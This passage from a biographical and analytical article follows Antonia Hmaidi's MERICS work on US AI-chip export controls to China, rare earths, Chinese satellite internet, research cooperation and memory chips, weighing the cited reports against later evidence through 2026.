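Hawkins and King (2025) reported in *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia's H20* that, after the chips became available again, Chinese officials sent companies notices discouraging their use, especially for government work. Leevi Saari, a policy fellow at the AI Now Institute, wrote that the Cyberspace Administration of China later banned companies from buying the chips.

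Hmaidi published two shorter pieces that summer. The first, a comment written with Arcesati, was published by MERICS on 7 July as *There's been a shift in US-China tech competition*, with the rest of the title calling this bad news for the rest of the world. The second, which MERICS lists under Hmaidi's name alone, appeared in the newspaper Münchner Merkur on 5 August. Its German title translates as "China is striving for dominance in AI, with consequences for the rest of the world". "Dominance" is a stronger word than "self-reliance", since a country can want to make its own chips without wanting to control anyone else's supply. The July report is mainly about China's effort to make its own chips.

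### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls argue that a shortage of computing power is China's main weakness and that foreign chips would ease the shortage. CFR makes this case, noting that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and is far better for training than anything else on sale in China. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) also credits the controls with preserving the American lead in computing power.

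Chang and colleagues' report also includes evidence from a February 2025 test, in which the Chinese benchmarking group SuperCLUE tried DeepSeek's R1 on 18 platforms. Many answers were slow, incomplete or missing, and two American companies, Perplexity and together.ai, performed best. Every platform offered the same model, so the differences must have come from hardware, engineering or the number of users. Chips were probably part of the explanation, but R1 had come out only weeks before, and a rush of users could have overwhelmed even a platform with good chips.

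China was also wasting some of its computing power, which export controls cannot explain. Chang and colleagues cited an estimate that up to 80 percent of China's newly built capacity was idle after companies and local governments rushed to build data centres.

Opponents argue that the controls push China to build its own industry faster. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) found that Chinese companies had begun to run strong open-weight models, and train some models, on chips from Huawei and Cambricon. It linked the controls to faster Chinese chip production and suggested that scarcity had encouraged more efficient models. In an article by DW, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called the controls counterproductive.

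The growth coincided with the controls, but that does not prove the controls caused it. China was already subsidising its chipmakers and trying to catch up in lithography well before the US restricted AI chips. Huawei's chairman credits the restrictions, but the company has an interest in persuading Washington that they have failed. DeepSeek's example does not clearly support either side. The company found ways to train R1 with unusually little computing power, but it said it had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States did not ban until October 2023.

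The events of 2025 are a better test of what would happen if Washington relaxed its export controls. When H20 sales became possible again, Chinese officials told companies to avoid the chips. If the controls were the main reason for China's push for self-reliance, it should have bought more American chips and worried less about replacing them. A World Economic Forum Q&A (2025) had predicted a similar response, with China treating renewed sales as a temporary opening and continuing to invest at home. Lifting the controls is unlikely to end the push for self-reliance, even if they started or accelerated it.

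The dispute is therefore partly about timing. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) sees the central question as how soon AI will transform the world and how good China's chips will be by then. A delay of a few years is valuable if the most important advances come within those years. If they come later, China may have a complete industry of its own and American companies will have lost a large market for little benefit.

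Hmaidi's work supports part of each argument. Hmaidi's solo 2024 brief traced Huawei's turn to domestic suppliers to the Entity List. The joint 2025 report found that the controls had strengthened China's determination, but also that American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on chipmaking equipment severely limited what its factories could do. These findings are compatible because a ban on finished chips gives Chinese chip companies customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, while a ban on the machines makes it harder to serve those customers. The case for restricting equipment is therefore stronger, at least if the aim is to slow China down.

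Chang and colleagues made recommendations for Europe and did not advise Washington to tighten or lift the controls. They thought Europe should not spend heavily on copying the whole AI stack. They recommended better data infrastructure and smaller, specialised models trained on Europe's industrial data, and wanted governments to decide whether Chinese models should be used in European systems at all.

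### The picture in late 2026

On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened controls beyond the H20, publishing a rule that allows sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. Trump had announced the change in December. The conditions included a 25 percent surcharge, a cap at half of the volume sold in the United States, and testing in American laboratories, according to Xpert.Digital, a German marketing blog. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at CFR, called the policy incoherent. He argued that strict enforcement would probably block most or all sales, while loose enforcement would not address the security risks acknowledged in the rule.

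Chinese companies also needed their own government's approval. All About Industries reported that using Nvidia chips in new Chinese data centres was highly controversial in Beijing, and cited the H20 as a precedent for refusal. In April 2026, members of the US Congress, unlike Trump, were seeking tighter export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) described a series of export control bills, including one against chip smuggling to China, but argued that controls on chips and hardware alone would not stop China from developing advanced AI.

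Huawei's production has probably grown considerably since the report. Xpert.Digital, a marketing blog, reported a plan to double output of the 910C to 600,000 in 2026, and a forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would fall from 66 percent in 2024 to 8 percent. The blog is a weak source for both numbers, and actual deliveries may differ from planned production. If the forecast is roughly right, the report's conclusion that Nvidia leads the Chinese market is out of date. Huawei would not necessarily have caught up technically, since Nvidia can also lose market share because of government decisions in Washington and Beijing.

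The strongest public models are still American, but Chinese models are now only months behind, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. In October 2025 DW listed Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the powerful models that Chinese companies were giving away while Western competitors often charged for theirs. Chang and colleagues had included Kimi and 01.AI among their examples of a shift from general-purpose models to specialised applications, such as medicine. 01.AI had announced that it would stop training new models, but Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, the month their report appeared.

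## European dependence, dual-use technology and a leading role at MERICS, 2025–2026

Until 2025 Hmaidi wrote mostly about what China could not yet make for itself. That April, China responded to Donald Trump's tariffs by restricting exports of seven rare earth elements and some of the magnets made from them. The restrictions disrupted European supply chains as well as American ones, according to MERICS's *China's rare-earths export controls*. Much of Hmaidi's work since then has been about Europe's own dependence, mainly on China.

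### Rare earths and the trade truce

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in strong permanent magnets. Wind turbines and fighter jets both need these magnets, and the EU imports 98 percent of them from China. European politicians publicly worried about carmakers but said little about weapons. At the end of September 2025, Hmaidi and Niklas Hintermayer, who coordinates the MERICS teams on technology and on foreign relations, pointed out in *China's rare-earths export controls hit EU rearmament* (Hintermayer and Hmaidi, 2025) that European missiles use rare earths in their guidance and control systems, so China's export controls could also slow rearmament.

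The EU already had a law for this problem, the Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, but Hintermayer and Hmaidi thought it had been ineffective because it came without public money. Mining and processing projects usually take up to 15 years to mature, and investors want assurance that someone will buy the output. Caremag, a recycling and refining plant that France is building with Japan, is meant to meet 15 percent of world demand for dysprosium and terbium oxides, but it depends entirely on commercial customers. A German industry alliance for buying raw materials, formed in 2011, dissolved in 2015 for lack of interest.

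Hintermayer and Hmaidi proposed using defence money to support the supply of rare earths that are recycled or come from outside China. EU countries expected to spend €381 billion on defence in 2025, 37 percent more than in 2021. Governments could require arms manufacturers to buy these materials, and could guarantee prices as the United States had begun to do. The proposal's weakness is that European governments do not disclose how much rare earth material their weapons contain, so it is hard to tell whether arms orders could keep even one plant in business. If the amounts are small, price guarantees would help more than procurement rules, because they could also cover sales to makers of cars and wind turbines.

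In October China tightened its licensing rules and extended them to rare earth processing technology, as MERICS's *How can the EU navigate China’s rare earths export controls* describes. On 30 October Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed on a truce. China suspended the new rules for a year, while the United States lowered tariffs and delayed some restrictions on the subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The suspension did not cover the April controls, according to Militär Aktuell's interview with Hintermayer, *Europe’s dependence on China*.

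That November, Hmaidi argued in *Trump-Xi trade truce gives Europe one last chance to finally de-risk* that Europe had been relying on luck. De-risking means reducing dangerous economic dependence on a country without ending trade with it. Europe had received several warnings. In 2024, Chinese controls on antimony left the German adhesives maker Henkel unable to deliver some products to the car industry, but it soon got export licences. After the April 2025 controls, European industry associations warned that production could stop, and China promised to process licences faster. In October, the German car parts maker Bosch cut production because China was blocking chips from Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner. Trump and Xi then agreed that shipments would resume. Each time, the relief came from outside Europe and the sense of urgency faded.

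Hmaidi wanted the EU to set minimum prices for rare earths or exclude Chinese ones, so that producers elsewhere could afford to invest. In Hmaidi's view, companies should find second and third suppliers for critical chips and build up stocks, and the EU could push them to do so with tariffs, security standards or local content requirements. Hmaidi warned that export licences were not a real solution, because applicants have to give the Chinese government valuable commercial data.

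These measures would raise costs for European manufacturers, at least at first, but Hmaidi did not estimate by how much. Cost is probably why companies had not already acted. The EU had excluded Nexperia from its funding because it was Chinese-owned, yet some car suppliers apparently still bought certain chips only from Nexperia. Hmaidi's doubts about the truce were justified in this case. In February 2026, Nexperia borrowed $60 million from a Dutch state investor to help replace its Chinese sites, which MERICS described as blocked since October.

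### Satellite internet

On 11 February 2026, Altynay Junusova, Rebecca Arcesati and Hmaidi published *Orbital geopolitics*, a MERICS report on satellite internet, as part of the China Tech Observatory. Satellite internet is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses.

Traditional communications satellites orbit so high that three to five of them can cover the Earth, except the poles. At that distance, data takes a long time to arrive and each satellite can carry little of it. In the accompanying podcast, MERICS's *Orbital geopolitics, with Antonia Hmaidi and Altynay Junusova*, Hmaidi explained that satellites in low Earth orbit can be as fast as a landline because they are much closer. But a provider needs between 400 and 1,000 of them to cover most of the planet. They circle the Earth in about 90 minutes, so the network has to keep passing each user from one satellite to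 the next. Starlink, owned by the American company SpaceX, has more than 7,000 satellites because more than 9 million users share their limited capacity.

China has two large state-led satellite projects. Guowang ("national network") is supposed to have 12,992 satellites by 2030, and SpaceSail, also called Qianfan, is supposed to have 15,000. When the report came out, they had launched only about 260 between them. SpaceSail had just over 100 in orbit, although it had planned to have about 650 by the end of 2025.

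China could lose some of its radio frequencies because of the delay. Satellites that are close together and use similar frequencies corrupt each other's data, so the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, allocates frequencies to each network. Allocation is first come, first served, but applicants have to use what they get. To keep their full rights, Guowang and SpaceSail each needed a tenth of their planned satellites in orbit by the end of 2026, or about 2,800 in total. At 18 satellites per rocket, the top of the range in the report, putting the remaining satellites in orbit would have taken about 140 launches. Junusova and colleagues called the target impossible. Hmaidi said in the podcast that it was unclear what the ITU would do, since it had never taken back frequencies on a large scale.

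China's main problem is that it has no reusable rocket. A launch costs about $21,000 per kilogram on China's single-use rockets and $2,700 to $3,000 on SpaceX's Falcon 9. (The report calls SpaceX 94 percent cheaper, but these figures give about 86 percent.) Several private companies, including LandSpace, are developing reusable rockets, and Junusova and colleagues thought a breakthrough could quickly lead to a large network. SpaceSail would also need many more satellites. Its manufacturer can make up to 300 a year, and at that rate the full network would take 50 years. Chinese companies are good at expanding production, so the satellite shortage may be easier to fix than the lack of reusable rockets, but the 2030 target still looks unachievable.

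Chinese space companies described as private often have funding linked to the state. Junusova and colleagues analysed data on 100 Chinese space companies and found that only 24 percent had disclosed no such funding.

Military uses explain much of the state's interest. Starlink's role in Ukraine surprised the Chinese army. Hmaidi said it lets soldiers send information from the battlefield to headquarters and change a drone's course in flight, in places where cables and base stations would not survive. Guowang is officially civilian, but it could provide the same fast connections for Chinese drones and mobile units, and Chinese military analysts see it as a counterweight to American capabilities in low orbit. Hmaidi told the podcast's host, Johannes Heller-John, that she thought Starlink's satellites would be legitimate targets in a war between the United States and China, and that both countries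 were testing anti-satellite missiles. China therefore wants to integrate satellites, undersea cables and ground stations so that communication continues if one part fails.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, reached similar conclusions about China's space programme as a whole. The commission wrote in *The Final Frontier* (2025) that China offers other countries satellite services partly to make them dependent on Chinese technology. SpaceSail was already working with six countries, including Brazil and Pakistan. SpaceSail has good reason to look abroad because, although Chinese providers have a protected market at home, where Starlink is not available, Hmaidi pointed out that almost everyone there already has 5G.

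European companies had helped China in this field, in at least one case with bad results. In 2017 the company behind SpaceSail joined German and American partners in the venture KLEO Connect, which planned more than 300 satellites. In 2021 a shareholder of the Chinese partner launched two satellites with the venture's specifications, orbital slot and frequency range without telling the Europeans. The German partner accused the Chinese side of trying to use the frequencies for its own network. The Chinese company disputes this. KLEO Connect has since gone bankrupt.

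Junusova and colleagues advised Europe to build its own network, as it had done for satellite navigation, and to concentrate on launch capacity, which it also lacks. They wanted governments to review all space cooperation with China and to offer developing countries affordable access, so that SpaceSail would not be the only cheap option. In the podcast, Hmaidi said Europe's most immediate concern was its dependence on Starlink and the United States. Hmaidi also said Europe had fewer than 300 satellites in orbit, but according to the report, the European operator Eutelsat alone has about 650.

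### Research cooperation with China

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of using civilian research and companies for military ends, and the reverse. In *Europe's research dilemma* (2026), Junusova and Hmaidi asked what this policy means for European scientists who work with Chinese partners. Their example was Earth observation satellites, which climate researchers use to find sources of emissions and monitor permafrost. The same images can reveal vehicle and ship movements. China describes its Yaogan satellites as civilian but also uses them for military reconnaissance.

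In February 2026 the European Commission excluded Chinese research organisations from direct funding under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. But the Commission does not control most public research money. Horizon Europe has about €94 billion for seven years, while national research budgets across the EU came to €128 billion in 2024 alone. The EU had also recommended better screening of research partners, but most member states had not made it legally binding.

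Junusova and Hmaidi argued that universities should assess each project and not just the partner institution. Most Chinese research organisations have some tie to the military or the security services, so checking institutions alone would flag nearly all of them and could not separate harmless projects from dangerous ones. This is a good argument against both blanket bans and blanket openness. Project checks would be difficult, because more Chinese institutes now conceal their military links, and expensive, as Junusova and Hmaidi acknowledged. Their examples support the claim that the Chinese army uses civilian satellite data, but none traces a military gain to a joint project with Europeans, so it is hard to judge how much the extra checks would improve security.

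### Memory chips

Hmaidi described an emerging dependence in *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot*, published by MERICS on 3 June 2026. Electronic devices mostly use two kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off, while NAND flash stores data permanently. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM, so manufacturers that devote more capacity to HBM have less for ordinary DRAM.

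Hmaidi argued that the companies dominating the DRAM market, South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron, were making ordinary memory scarce and expensive by moving production to AI memory, which earned them more. China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) in DRAM and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) in NAND were expanding to fill the gap, and YMTC expected to more than double its capacity by 2027. European makers of cars, industrial machinery and medical equipment need large amounts of ordinary memory, and Europe produces none. If they switched whole product lines to Chinese chips, Beijing could later cut off the supply, as it had done with Nexperia's chips.

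Europe once had a DRAM industry. Its leading company, Qimonda in Germany, went bankrupt in 2009. SemiAnalysis' *China’s CXMT is set to challenge DRAM* traces CXMT's core technology to Qimonda.

Hmaidi advised European companies to stockpile memory chips and to keep Western chips certified and in use. Hmaidi also wanted the EU to update its Chips Act, which focuses on chips other than memory, and warned American and Korean memory manufacturers against relying on customers in a single sector.

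Later evidence confirms the shortage. In *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, CSIS describes the same shift to HBM and expects little relief before new factories open, in late 2027 at the earliest. A Bosch executive said that higher memory prices had added about €2 billion to the company's costs worldwide, according to Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits*. The shortage makes Hmaidi's advice to stockpile hard to follow, because companies would have to buy extra chips when they are most expensive, which would worsen the shortage.

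CXMT has benefited greatly. Chan (2026) reported in *A Chinese chip maker’s shares surged 466% in their first day* that it raised at least $8.6 billion when it listed in Shanghai on 27 July 2026, and that its shares rose 466 percent that day. CXMT had 9 percent of the DRAM market by revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier but down from 10 percent in the second quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by 박 (2026) in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Counterpoint thought the share could fall further as competitors sell more HBM. Hmaidi's argument is about the ordinary memory that those competitors are neglecting, so such a fall would not refute it.

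Hmaidi's expectation that low prices would attract Europeans to Chinese memory is less certain. CXMT's gross margin in that quarter was almost 90 percent, so it was hardly selling at a discount to win customers. For now, its main attraction is that it has chips to sell. *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (Ang, 2026) cites one analyst's estimate that CXMT's chips were two to three generations behind and cost 20 to 30 percent more to make per bit. Another analyst expected most global companies to use CXMT only as a second source. US restrictions also keep the company from buying the best chipmaking tools. CXMT may be narrowing the gap, since DIGITIMES reported in September that the company had begun mass production of a fifth-generation DRAM process and claimed to be close to the leaders.

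European dependence on CXMT remains a forecast. In 2025, 97 percent of the company's sales were in greater China, according to Morningstar, although some of those chips presumably reached Europe inside phones and computers. Carmakers adopt new chips more slowly because they must test and approve each component. S&P Global (2026) noted in February that CXMT had no DRAM qualified to the usual automotive standard, but that carmakers and their suppliers were evaluating Chinese memory, especially for vehicles they would not sell in the United States. By November some leading carmakers had begun to use chips from CXMT and other Chinese suppliers, according to *存储芯片涨价冲击汽车业，车企如何破局* (张, 2026). Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix had about 90 percent of the car memory market in 2025.

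The slow approval process gives Europe time, but it also supports Hmaidi's advice to keep Western chips certified, because a carmaker that lets a certification lapse cannot quickly return to its old supplier. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* sets out a case for buying Chinese memory: CXMT's output could ease the shortage until its competitors have enough capacity in 2028. It also acknowledges that buyers might become dependent on CXMT. Hmaidi's position is compatible with buying some Chinese memory, provided that companies keep their other suppliers.

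### Promotion and public commentary

Hmaidi was promoted between 11 February 2026, the date of the satellite podcast, and 3 June, when the new title appeared in the memory comment. MERICS lists Hmaidi and Arcesati as co-leads of the program on science, technology and innovation policy.

Outside MERICS, Hmaidi has commented mostly on China's technological progress and what it means for other countries, as in the remarks to Nikkei Asia and the Münchner Merkur article. CHOICE, a website that covers China's activities in central and eastern Europe, also published the comment on rare earths, as *China’s Rare-Earths Export Controls Hit EU Rearmament*.

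Hmaidi spoke in two sessions at the Delphi Economic Forum in Greece, probably in April 2024, one on the EU's Chips Act and the other on protecting new technologies. On 31 July 2026, MERICS released a video of Hmaidi discussing China's approach to economic security.
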